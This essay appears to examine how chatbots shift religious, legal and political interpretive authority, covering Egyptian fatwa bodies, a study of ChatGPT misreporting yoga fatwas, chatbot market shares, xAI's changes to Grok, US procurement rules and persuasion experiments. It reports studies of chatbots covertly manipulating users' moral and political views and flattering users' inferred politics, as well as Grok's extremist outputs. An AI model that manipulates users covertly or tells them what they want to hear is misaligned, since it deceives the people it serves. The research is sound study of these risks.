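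Egypt's minister of religious endowments tested AI by having it write a Friday sermon, which he rated 8 out of 10. This led to rumours that the government would stop letting imams write their own sermons, and the cabinet's media centre denied them on 8 September, almost certainly in 2023. The rumours were believable because the ministry already set the subject of each week's sermon. In 2016 it had also tried to make every imam read out the same text, but al-Azhar's senior scholars rejected the plan.

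A government that automated sermons might also get less from them. Jackson and colleagues studied temples in Japan and Singapore where robots had preached, and their finding is the title of their paper, *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. Listeners found the robots less credible than human preachers and thought less of the temples that used them. A machine that the ministry controls could not refuse to praise the president, as an imam might, so its praise would carry as little weight as the approval of a judge whom the king can replace at will.

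In Iran, the Qom Seminary, the largest Shiite institution in the world, has partnered with the city's leading AI research centre. Leading clerics there say that AI can help scholars prepare fatwas without replacing them, though others are more critical. A good search tool could save a scholar weeks of work on precedents. But if most scholars relied on the same tool, whoever ran it could affect which precedents they found.

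In January 2026 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the government body that issues fatwas, ruled that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran. It argued that chatbots do not understand the text, that they combine contradictory sources, some of them distorted or written by unqualified people, and that nobody with specialist knowledge checks the result. It said Muslims should instead consult recognised commentaries, qualified scholars and established religious institutions, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*.

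Egypt's grand mufti, Nazir Ayyad, who heads Dar al-Ifta, says that asking a chatbot a religious question is not necessarily wrong, as long as people understand that the answer is not a fatwa. This ruling is less strict than the headline suggests. In *Resolving Family Issues*, his main worry is that a chatbot lacks information about the person asking. A wife who asks whether her divorce is valid may leave out the fact that decides the answer. A mufti can ask her about it, and he is responsible for what he tells her.

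These are good reasons, but most of the people giving them work for a state. Egypt's president appoints the grand mufti. President Sisi also sponsored a Cairo conference on muftis and AI held by Ayyad's international association of fatwa authorities, as Ayyad gratefully notes in *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026), written for Jordan's official fatwa department, takes a similar position. It accepts AI only under the supervision of a mufti, who must follow his institution's approved method. This rule keeps out unreliable chatbots, but it would equally restrain a human scholar who disagreed with the institution.

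Dar al-Ifta already had its own fatwa app, which issued 3,470 fatwas in 2024. In Mecca's Grand Mosque, Saudi authorities have installed a robot that answers questions from a database and can connect worshippers to senior clerics by video. Qatar is backing Fanar, a family of Arabic language models designed to reflect Islamic values. These governments mostly object to religious AI that is not supervised by people they trust.

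### Fourteen questions about yoga

Chatbots might help scholars reach more people if they reported the scholars' rulings accurately. In *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Jan (2026) tested whether they do, using fatwas on yoga. Muslim scholars disagree about yoga because of its Hindu origins. Some forbid it completely, and others allow the exercises without the chanting and meditation.

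Jan collected 14 fatwas that scholars and institutions had published online in countries from Zambia to Singapore. In June 2025 he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, one plain question about each, such as what Indonesia's council of scholars had ruled on yoga, and asked no follow-up questions. He marked an answer as accurate if its conclusion matched the fatwa's, even if the reasoning was weak. He marked it as wrong if it contradicted the fatwa, reversed the fatwa's meaning by confusing one scholar with another, invented a ruling, or denied that a published ruling existed.

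ChatGPT got six rulings right and eight wrong, and all eight mistakes made the ruling appear more permissive. It linked to the correct video of the Saudi preacher Assim al-Hakeem forbidding yoga, but reported that he allowed it, using quotations from a different scholar named al-Hakeem. It cited a Zambian institution's fatwa on a fertility treatment instead of the one on yoga. It also told Jan that two institutions had issued no ruling and would probably permit yoga, when both had published prohibitions.

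Three of the eight mistakes are debatable. By Jan's summary, Dar al-Ifta ruled that yoga as mere physical movement does not violate Islam, although it objected to the name. ChatGPT replied that Dar al-Ifta permits purely physical yoga, and Jan marked this wrong. He also marked wrong similar answers about a Malaysian council and the Qatari site IslamWeb, whose rulings also seem to leave some room for exercise without the religious elements. If we count these three as correct, ChatGPT got nine right and five wrong.

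After this correction, seven of the 14 fatwas allow physical yoga in some form, and ChatGPT reported all seven correctly. The other seven forbid it outright, and ChatGPT got only two of those right. Its total was nine, while a program that always replied "exercise is fine, but leave out the worship" would have scored seven. When ChatGPT was uncertain, it seems to have defaulted to the moderate answer that is most common online.

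The study covers one subject and a model that is now old, with each question asked only once. Newer models may well find the right pages more often. But this kind of error matters for clergies without a single head, because in Auriol and Platteau's model they restrain rulers through the strictest clerics, whose support costs too much to buy. Yoga matters little to the state, but if a chatbot made the same mistake about a fatwa against a new tax, it would soften the rulings most inconvenient for the government, without anyone having asked it to.

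### Does power pass to whoever runs the chatbot?

Mohammad Taha Ali, a postgraduate student in New Delhi, argues that scholars are losing power to the companies that control how believers reach them. In Middle East Forum's *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, he calls the companies' power "infrastructure authority", meaning the power to influence religious conduct by managing access to religious knowledge rather than by interpreting it. Even a scholar's best answer will have little effect if the chatbot shows a different one first. Ali thinks transnational companies are now replacing states as the main regulators of religious guidance.

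Experiments suggest that chatbots can influence people's moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's answers to a moral dilemma even when it gave no reasons. The researchers conclude that chatbots give their developers considerable power over moral judgment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot with hidden instructions to move people's moral ratings up or down and never reveal which. The short conversations had lasting effects. An operator could give a religious chatbot similar instructions, and believers would have no easy way to find out.

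Ali's claim about states is less convincing. He acknowledges that Middle Eastern governments regulate clerics and mosques, but they can regulate apps too. China already makes companies test their chatbots' political answers before release. Dubai shut down its own fatwa service without consulting any technology company, and Qatar is paying for a model. Rulers have also long drawn power from controlling access. The Ottoman sultans decided which scholars had mosques, courts and salaries, and so whom most people could consult.

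Running a chatbot also doesn't give its operator the accepted right to say what Islamic law requires. Jan asked ChatGPT what particular scholars had ruled, and a believer who asks in this way still cares about the scholar. The tobacco protest of 1891 gives some idea of how much an operator could do. If Iranians had relied on a chatbot for religious advice, its operator could have told each of them privately that Shirazi's fatwa was a forgery, as some people suspected anyway. This would have had a good chance of confusing Shirazi's followers and might have delayed the boycott by weeks. But Shirazi could still have confirmed the ban by telegraph, and smokers in the bazaar would have seen other people putting away their pipes. The operator would have had almost no chance of leading Shirazi's followers itself.

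Control of access therefore matters most when believers have no other way to check what a scholar said. It would matter much more if people stopped caring which scholar said it.

### Asking a chatbot and following a cleric

So far, people who use chatbots for moral advice don't seem to be abandoning religion. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Respondents reported how often they prayed, attended services and asked an AI chatbot for moral advice. More observant people asked chatbots more often, with modest correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The relationship remained after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics.

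Religious people's greater use of chatbots for moral guidance came mostly from a general habit of asking for advice. They more often sought moral guidance from 13 other kinds of source, and people who did that also asked chatbots more. A smaller part of the difference came from a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions, which was somewhat more common among the observant. Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots add to believers' other sources of guidance rather than replace them.

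The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second needs better evidence. The 13 sources excluded clergy and scripture because the researchers wanted to keep religion separate from the general habit of seeking advice. They surveyed each person only once, so they could not see whether people who began asking a chatbot later saw a pastor less often. Each sample included just four Muslims, so we can learn little from the results about people who might otherwise consult a mufti. The researchers do not claim that people followed the advice they got.

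Surveys of trust in AI's religious advice can seem contradictory. The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025. Its *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30 per cent said spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did 34 per cent of practising Christians and 39 per cent of Generation Z. But Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of the roughly 5,000 Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center wanted AI to play no part in religious advice.

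Pew asked what AI should do, while Barna asked people to compare it with a pastor. Someone who trusts neither AI nor pastors can truthfully call the two equally trustworthy. In the Barna survey, 27 per cent of non-Christians agreed with the statement, according to Christianity Daily, and many of them presumably had no pastor. Barna produced the survey with Gloo, which sells AI to churches and benefits if pastors think the matter is urgent.

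Barna's other answers show that people can use AI for religion and still want clergy. Among practising Christians, 48 per cent would trust AI to help them grow spiritually, but 72 per cent worry about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. About four in ten say it has already helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, and a third want their pastor's guidance on how to use it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the share of pastors who write or edit sermons with AI rose from 12 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent. Some people may therefore get words from the same model whether they listen to a pastor or ask a chatbot.

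### Freedom from gatekeepers, or a smaller following

The best case for religious chatbots starts with the poor treatment some people receive from clergy when they need help. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, took her sister to a famous guru after the sister's 27-year-old daughter died in a car crash. He told the mother that the death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family turned to ChatGPT, which Vaidyanathan found easier to talk to because it did not judge them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found more than 20 online discussions in which people without accessible human guidance used AI to interpret religious texts or find meaning.

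A chatbot can also help believers notice when clergy are serving a ruler. Suppose Egyptians could have asked one about the 1979 peace treaty with Israel. It could have told them that al-Azhar had forbidden such a peace in 1962, explained the arguments on each side and quoted scholars in other countries whom Egypt's president did not appoint. The president would still have controlled al-Azhar's ruling, but the ruling would have been less useful to him. This argument is strongest where the state already pays the clergy, because believers there lose little independent guidance by turning to a chatbot. It also depends on the government letting people use a chatbot that the government does not control.

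The case against chatbots is stronger where clergy are independent. Egypt's medieval head judges were safest from dismissal when they had a popular following. A cleric builds a following partly by being useful to people over many years. Families he helped through a divorce or bereavement may trust him later when he tells them to disobey an unjust order. If they take those troubles to a chatbot, they may get equally good advice, but nobody they know will have earned their trust by giving it. Waleed Kadous, who built a Muslim chatbot called Ansari, worries that models focus on the user instead of the community, and that religious practice will become more individual.

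This could have political effects even if doctrine does not change. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), two-thirds of Americans who regularly attend services had heard their clergy speak about political or social issues. Black churches in particular have long been centres of activism as well as faith (Word In Black, 2026). During the civil rights movement, they gave protesters meeting halls, money and leaders whose salaries did not come from white employers. Even a chatbot that explained the constitutional case against segregation to every member of a congregation could not have provided a place to plan a bus boycott.

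The worry depends on the assumption that people who take their questions to a chatbot will eventually stop coming, which nobody has yet shown. Vaidyanathan's family used ChatGPT and later found a guru they liked. Andrew Davison, a theologian at Oxford, expects pastoral work to be among the jobs least threatened by AI, partly because many priests spend more time on rituals than on giving advice. Few believers want a chatbot to conduct a funeral. People who ask a chatbot some of their questions may still see their priest at weddings and on Sundays. Gatherings of this kind helped Poles see how many others opposed the government.

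Muslim scholars have more to lose, because answering questions is a larger part of their work. Shiite scholars are especially exposed, because each believer chooses a mujtahid to follow and pays religious taxes to him. Those taxes helped the scholars defy the shah. A believer who asks a chatbot to summarise what several mujtahids have ruled, then picks the answer he prefers, no longer has an obvious mujtahid to pay.

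## General chatbots from a few firms: authority gathered or spread

Far more people use general chatbots than religious ones. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September 2026, and Google reported 950 million monthly users for its Gemini app in July. These products answer religious questions along with many that people used to take to lawyers, doctors, teachers and newspapers. The companies that run them could therefore take influence from every profession that interprets something for the public.

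### How concentrated the market is

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) estimates that seven large chatbot websites received 10.68 billion visits in October 2026. ChatGPT had 56.6 per cent of them, Gemini 24.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 11.7 per cent. The estimate leaves out the assistant inside Meta's apps and large Chinese chatbots such as Doubao, so the three companies' true shares are lower. The ranking is the same when measured by users. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* puts ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent in May, Gemini at 27.7 and Claude at 10.3.

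ChatGPT had 76.5 per cent of visits in February 2025, when few of its users used the two sites that are now serious alternatives. But the three largest sites together had 94 per cent of visits then and have 93 per cent now.

Google also puts AI-written answers above the links in many search results. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI as a centralising technology, cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when such an answer appeared. A study of searches in January and February 2026 found that the answers cut clicks to other sites by 38 per cent, and that the share of searches ending without any click rose from 54 to 72 per cent. The other sites still supply much of the information, but fewer readers see who wrote it. News organisations also lose revenue, and Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) warns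 that chatbots' answers could get worse if the institutions they draw on go bankrupt.

### Why experts might regain influence

On social media, people without credentials can reach millions of readers without first persuading an editor. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models will move influence back to experts, because chatbots' answers lean heavily towards what experts think. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* credits him with the word "technocratising" for this effect, from his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*.

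Part of his argument is about money. Social media companies profit from attention, and a false post can attract as much of it as a true one. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams's view that this goal "cuts against" producing partisan or false answers, as does the risk of lawsuits. Vox gives the example of law firms, which will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong. In practice, it is hard to bias some of a model's answers without damaging the rest, which makes it difficult to build one that reasons carefully for lawyers but flatters everyone else.

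Williams also thinks chatbots explain expert opinion better than experts do. According to the news site Hvylya's summary, they can answer each person's particular doubts and never get tired or condescending. People also lose no status when they concede a point to a chatbot in private.

There is some evidence for this. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which users of the social network X asked the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. The two agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in few. When accessed through its developer interface, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The answers also moved users towards the chatbots' conclusions. But most of these requests presumably concerned facts that someone could look up. Whether a king may tax salt without the chief judge's approval is a harder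 question, and two chatbots could agree on it because they had learned from the same one-sided books.

The Argument reaches a similar conclusion from how companies make the models. Only the largest companies and states can afford the computers for a leading model. They draw on the same pool of a few thousand researchers and train on much of the same text. That text over-represents newspapers and academic publishers, and later training steers the models towards mainstream expert opinion, so a chatbot's mistakes usually lean towards conventional opinion. The essay adds that printing also had centralising effects. It helped London English displace other varieties and gave states the paperwork they needed to tax and administer. This fits the Reformation evidence, in which princes often gained more from print than readers did.

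A shared view of the facts can make it easier or harder to restrain a government. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews compares chatbots with American television in the mid-1960s, when 90 per cent of sets in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three news programmes. Because so many people watched the same news, it mattered when the newsreader Walter Cronkite came out against the Vietnam War. But such moments were rare, and the networks relied mostly on official sources. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. If chatbots have a similar effect, they may make it easier for established scientists to contradict a president but harder for a dissenting minority to be heard.

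Williams expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics, and he thinks a change in immigration policy would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media. He also draws a comparison with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who a century ago wanted official "intelligence bureaus" to supply citizens with facts. In Hvylya's account of that comparison, Williams accepts that experts are often biased or wrong and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of opinion.

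Models also adjust their answers to the person asking, which weakens the case for convergence. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six models. All six leaned left by default, but their answers shifted a long way when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites a Brazilian study in which many models moved towards the user's declared ideology, whether left or right. Matthews regards this tendency as the main reason to doubt his theory. A chatbot that tells each side what it already thinks does not spread expert opinion. It also does little to check a ruler, because it would tell loyal subjects that the ruler is right.

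### Deciding what contested words mean

Experts broadly agree about vaccines, but not about what counts as an unjust law or a tyrant, and clergies and judges drew much of their power from answering such questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models increasingly settle these questions by choosing one meaning for a word that has several legitimate ones.

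In 2023 a new law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing every book. The rule is clear for some books, but others, such as the Bible, could be classified either way. If officials had decided such cases themselves, they might have argued about the law's purpose, and parents could have challenged them. A yes or no from ChatGPT hides that the classification was debatable.

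Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the displacement of interpretive authority. The power to settle a meaning passes from people who must defend their choice in public to those who design and deploy the model. The designers make much of that choice before anyone asks the model a question. A company may train a model to judge its own answers by written principles that use words such as "harmful" or "biased", and the training has to favour some reading of those words. In one experiment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, several models applied a company's principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85 per cent of them about what counted as humanity's benefit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this shows that reasonable people could disagree too, and that fixing it by making the models agree would only conceal the choice.

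Human institutions also have to settle meanings, but a court gives reasons under a judge's name, and the losing side can appeal. A chatbot offers no appeal, gives its reading to a huge number of users, and sounds so confident that people may treat its answer as final.

Precise definitions could also make it harder to organise opposition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a slogan such as "we are the 99%" can unite people with different grievances because it is vague. In Poland in the 1970s, Catholics and the secular left could both demand freedom without agreeing on what the law should say about abortion. If people on each side had asked a chatbot exactly what the other side meant, the alliance might have been harder to form.

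*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* collects examples and does not measure how often this happens. Some of its evidence also shows that models do not all resolve ambiguity the same way, since they use different definitions of hate speech. The Iowa officials gave up their authority partly because of how they used ChatGPT. They could have asked it to list the borderline books and explain why each was difficult, and then decided for themselves.

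### The case that authority spreads

For most of history, anyone who wanted to challenge a ruler's reading of the law needed an educated person's help. Henry IV and Gregory VII each had scholars to search old texts for arguments, but villages did not. That help is now very cheap. According to Momentic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, costs $0.10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and $0.50 per million it writes. At these prices, it can read a 10,000-word law and write 1,000 words of advice for about a fifth of a cent. In the salt kingdom, each village could check whether the chief judge had quoted the old law correctly and ask what earlier judges had ruled.

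People can also ask for the best argument on any side. An official, a tax protester and a monk could each get a competent brief from the same chatbot, whatever answer it would have given unprompted. Large organisations have always been able to pay for this help, so small ones gain most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundraising experiment in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

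The Argument replies that the printing press also produced books on every side, but printers and other gatekeepers decided what to print. In the same way, chatbots can produce arguments for every side while a few companies control the models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. Even if everyone had equal access to the chatbot, it could refuse only the tax protester's request. The Chinese models that helped a user organise a petition in Canada, but not in China, show that this can happen.

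Competition gives the protester some protection, because he can take a refused request to another company. It also makes tampering easier to spot, because people will notice if one chatbot suddenly describes a tax revolt as terrorism and two others don't. Competition helps much less with errors that all the models share from training on the same sources.

Open-weight models offer stronger protection, since their developers cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The strongest of them lag the best closed models by months, but that gap matters little for a task like explaining a statute. Chinese companies make many of the leading ones. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved people's political opinions roughly two-thirds as far as Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5.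 A university or a church can also retrain an open-weight model. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were generally more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, but that training them on different political material could change this substantially.

The number of people who benefit is hard to estimate. DeepSeek's own website had 3.5 per cent of visits to the seven large chatbots in October 2026, and 32.1 per cent of those from Russia in September. But these figures cover only the service that DeepSeek runs under Chinese law, not the copies that others run. Outsiders also depend on companies to keep releasing new models, because training a leading model from scratch is still too expensive for almost everyone else.

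Giving each person good advice is not enough to organise resistance. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. In the salt kingdom, a chatbot could convince forty villages in separate private conversations that the tax was unlawful, but each might still be afraid to act alone because none would know what the others had heard. Grok's replies on X are an exception, since everyone reading a discussion sees the same answer.

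### What happened when xAI changed Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is the clearest test so far of whether an owner can make a chatbot adopt his opinions. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once.

According to The Argument, xAI later told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that opinions from the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler, and xAI had to withdraw many of the changes. Reporters then found that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering divisive questions, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note.

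None of this made Grok a reliable supporter of its owner. One analysis placed Grok 4 slightly to the left of Claude. The New York Times found that Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. In January 2026 Musk claimed on X that Renée Good, whom an immigration officer had shot dead in Minneapolis, had tried to run people over. When a user asked Grok whether the video supported this, it said no.

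The Argument concludes that the influence of a model's training text is hard to override, but says a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might succeed. That possibility deserves more weight than the essay gives it. xAI's failures came from hurried changes that affected far more than anyone intended, while Chinese companies have changed how their models treat Chinese politics without making them useless for other work. So an owner can change a chatbot's answers quickly, but needs time and skill to change only the ones he cares about.

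The scandals did little visible damage to Grok's popularity. By Momentic's figures, it had 2.6 per cent of visits in May 2025, 2.4 per cent that October and 3.5 per cent in January 2026. Its visits peaked in March 2026 and had fallen by more than a third by October. If users had left over MechaHitler, the drop should have come much earlier. But these figures cover only Grok's website, and new versions or features may have attracted visitors who would otherwise have stayed away.

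### The American order on ideological bias

The United States government has tried to influence models as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which lets federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases to keep out.

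In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on how agencies should carry out the order. Government Executive (2025) reported that models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Agencies also had to review their existing contracts. The memo exempted national security systems and open-source models.

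The dispute over these principles is about who decides whether a model meets them, since few people would object to them as written. The privacy group EPIC and its allies criticised a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The draft let the government test models against its own benchmarks but did not define what "unbiased" required. A company that failed could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its product. EPIC feared that an administration could use this to press developers to change their models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

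The GSA issued its clause around 1 October 2026, after incorporating some of the comments. It issued the clause as a deviation from existing regulations so that agencies could use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). By 23 October, the Pentagon had sent guidance to its own buyers in support of the president's directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

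The U.S. government's terms for the chatbots it buys are much weaker than China's content rules, which apply to every chatbot offered to the public. An American company can refuse the terms and lose only its federal customers, or build a separate version for the government and leave the public one unchanged. But a separate version costs money, and a company that wants good relations with the administration may find it simpler to change the model for everyone.

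### How far chatbots change political views

An owner who controlled a chatbot's answers would still have to convince its users. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems and human persuaders discussed British policy questions with participants by text. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after each chat. The AI moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

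The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This is a problem for Williams's argument because the patience and knowledge that help a chatbot explain expert opinion would help its owner spread falsehoods nearly as well.

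When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues tested what a chatbot's owner could do secretly during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, and after four weeks divided them at random. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal chatbot over the same period, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

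The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hints would have shifted it by one point, which is within the margin of error. Four in ten people in the hints group never saw a hint, although the researchers had chosen a subject that should come up often and added features to encourage talk about the economy.

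Timing partly explains the tenfold difference. Participants gave their opinions right after the open conversation, while many had seen their last hint days or weeks earlier. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a seventh of the AI's effect survived. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much, it would fall to about 0.05, not far above the effect of the hints. This is only a rough comparison, since the countries and subjects differed. But Velez and colleagues also found a larger effect, 0.099, among people who had an opening for a hint in the last 24 hours. Lasting persuasion appears difficult by either method, and an owner would do best to reach people just before they vote or decide whether to join a protest.

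Unsolicited hints are also a poor test of interpretive authority. A villager who asks whether the salt tax is lawful wants an answer, and a dishonest answer could mislead him much more easily than a passing remark in a conversation about recipes. Such questions are a small share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week of September 2026, when 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. But questions may matter politically even when they are rare, since religious taxes and tobacco were probably a small share of what Iranians asked their clergy about before the clergy-backed tobacco boycott of 1891.

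### What it would cost to win over three companies

Auriol and Platteau use a model to explain why a clergy with a single leader is cheaper for a ruler to buy off. They did not write about AI, so applying their reasoning to AI companies is an inference, and it depends on how users would react. These companies seem easy for a ruler to win over, because there are so few of them and each controls its model more completely than Pope Paschal II controlled the bishops who shouted down his agreement in 1111.

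However, rivalry between the companies can make them expensive for a ruler to win over. Suppose three companies have 60, 24 and 12 million users, and each million users is worth 1 coin. A ruler wants all three chatbots to say that his salt tax is lawful. If one company agrees while another refuses, a third of the first company's users move to the one that refused. If all three agree, only one user in twelve leaves for a model beyond the ruler's reach.

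The smallest company would lose 1 coin if it agreed along with the others. If it alone refused, it would gain a third of the other two companies' 84 million users, worth 28 coins, so it will want 29 coins to agree. By the same reasoning, the middle company will want 26 and the largest 17. The smallest company is therefore the most expensive to buy, like the strictest cleric in a clergy without a head. The ruler has to pay the three companies 72 coins in total, whereas a single company with all 96 million users would want only 8.

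A ruler can avoid this cost by making the same demand of all three companies at once. If a law binds them equally, users have no rival to move to, and the ruler doesn't have to pay anyone. China's rules work this way, while the American order leaves companies free to refuse. Negotiating with the companies together could have some of the same effect. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. The accord shows that a government can deal with the main suppliers as a group, though it doesn't mean the administration wanted to control their chatbots' answers.

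The price also depends on whether users leave. If only one in a hundred would leave in either case, the three companies would accept less than 3 coins in total. A visibly servile chatbot might lose its users, just as servile judges in medieval Egypt could not keep a following. But people also use chatbots to write code and plan holidays, so they may stay even if they no longer believe what the chatbot says about taxes.

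The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had received the hints were somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as the others, but the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so the message counts are weak evidence of whether they would have left. Grok's visitors were free to leave, and the scandals of 2025 did not visibly drive them away.

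Researchers could run a better test by following unpaid users who could easily switch chatbots, and telling a random half about a real change that a company had made under government pressure. They would need to measure separately whether people kept using the chatbot and whether they kept believing its political answers. The ruler would gain very little if informed users stayed but discounted those answers, but he would have an obedient and trusted interpreter if they stayed and still believed them.

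The American contract rules give researchers a chance to look for such a change. From October 2026, they could ask the public versions of the main chatbots the same questions every week, along with the versions sold to the government where they can get access. They would have to pose as users with different politics, because the models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. If only the government versions shifted, that would suggest that companies were keeping the two versions separate. If the public versions of several companies shifted together soon after a federal demand, and open-weight copies downloaded earlier did not, that would be strong evidence that the government had influenced what the chatbots told the public.

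## Universities and experts when AI does intellectual work

Tests like these need people who understand language models but do not work for the companies that sell them. Many of those people are at universities. AI could weaken these scholars by damaging universities, or by making governments and companies less dependent on scholars' work even if the universities survive.

### How AI might destroy institutions

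The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that AI damages institutions from within. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and focus mainly on the rule of law, universities and the press.

In their usage, a hospital is an organisation and medicine is an institution. An institution consists of the norms and values, often unwritten, that people in a field share, such as the expectation that newspapers correct their mistakes. It lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. It also needs a hierarchy, so that somebody answers for each decision, and enough independence for members to use their own judgement. Its rules change slowly, as members apply them to new cases and argue about the results.

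Hartzog and Silbey then argue that the design of AI systems encourages people to hand over skilled work, among other things. Suppose a law firm lets a chatbot draft its contracts. The junior lawyers get less practice, and the senior lawyers no longer pass on what they know by correcting the juniors' drafts. Hartzog and Silbey think the institution loses either way, because its lawyers gradually become less skilled if the chatbot's contracts are good, and someone has to find and fix the mistakes if they are bad.

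*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) explains why even a model's correct answers could do harm. The paper distinguishes understanding why a claim is true from accepting it because the source is reliable. A profession needs members who understand, but the more often a model is right, the less reason they would have to make the effort.

AI also moves decisions away from people who can object to them. When an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to cover, a patient may learn that she owes more but not why, and the insurer's own staff may not know either. Hartzog and Silbey contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported an American missile launch in 1983. He disobeyed orders by not alerting his superiors, and the report turned out to be a system error. The Ming grand secretaries who returned the Jiajing emperor's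 orders unopened could also refuse, and a ruler who automates such posts removes that opportunity.

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, who then get less practice at dealing with disagreement. AI can also reduce trust between colleagues. In a study they cite, 42 per cent of people who received careless AI-generated work from a colleague thought that colleague less trustworthy afterwards.

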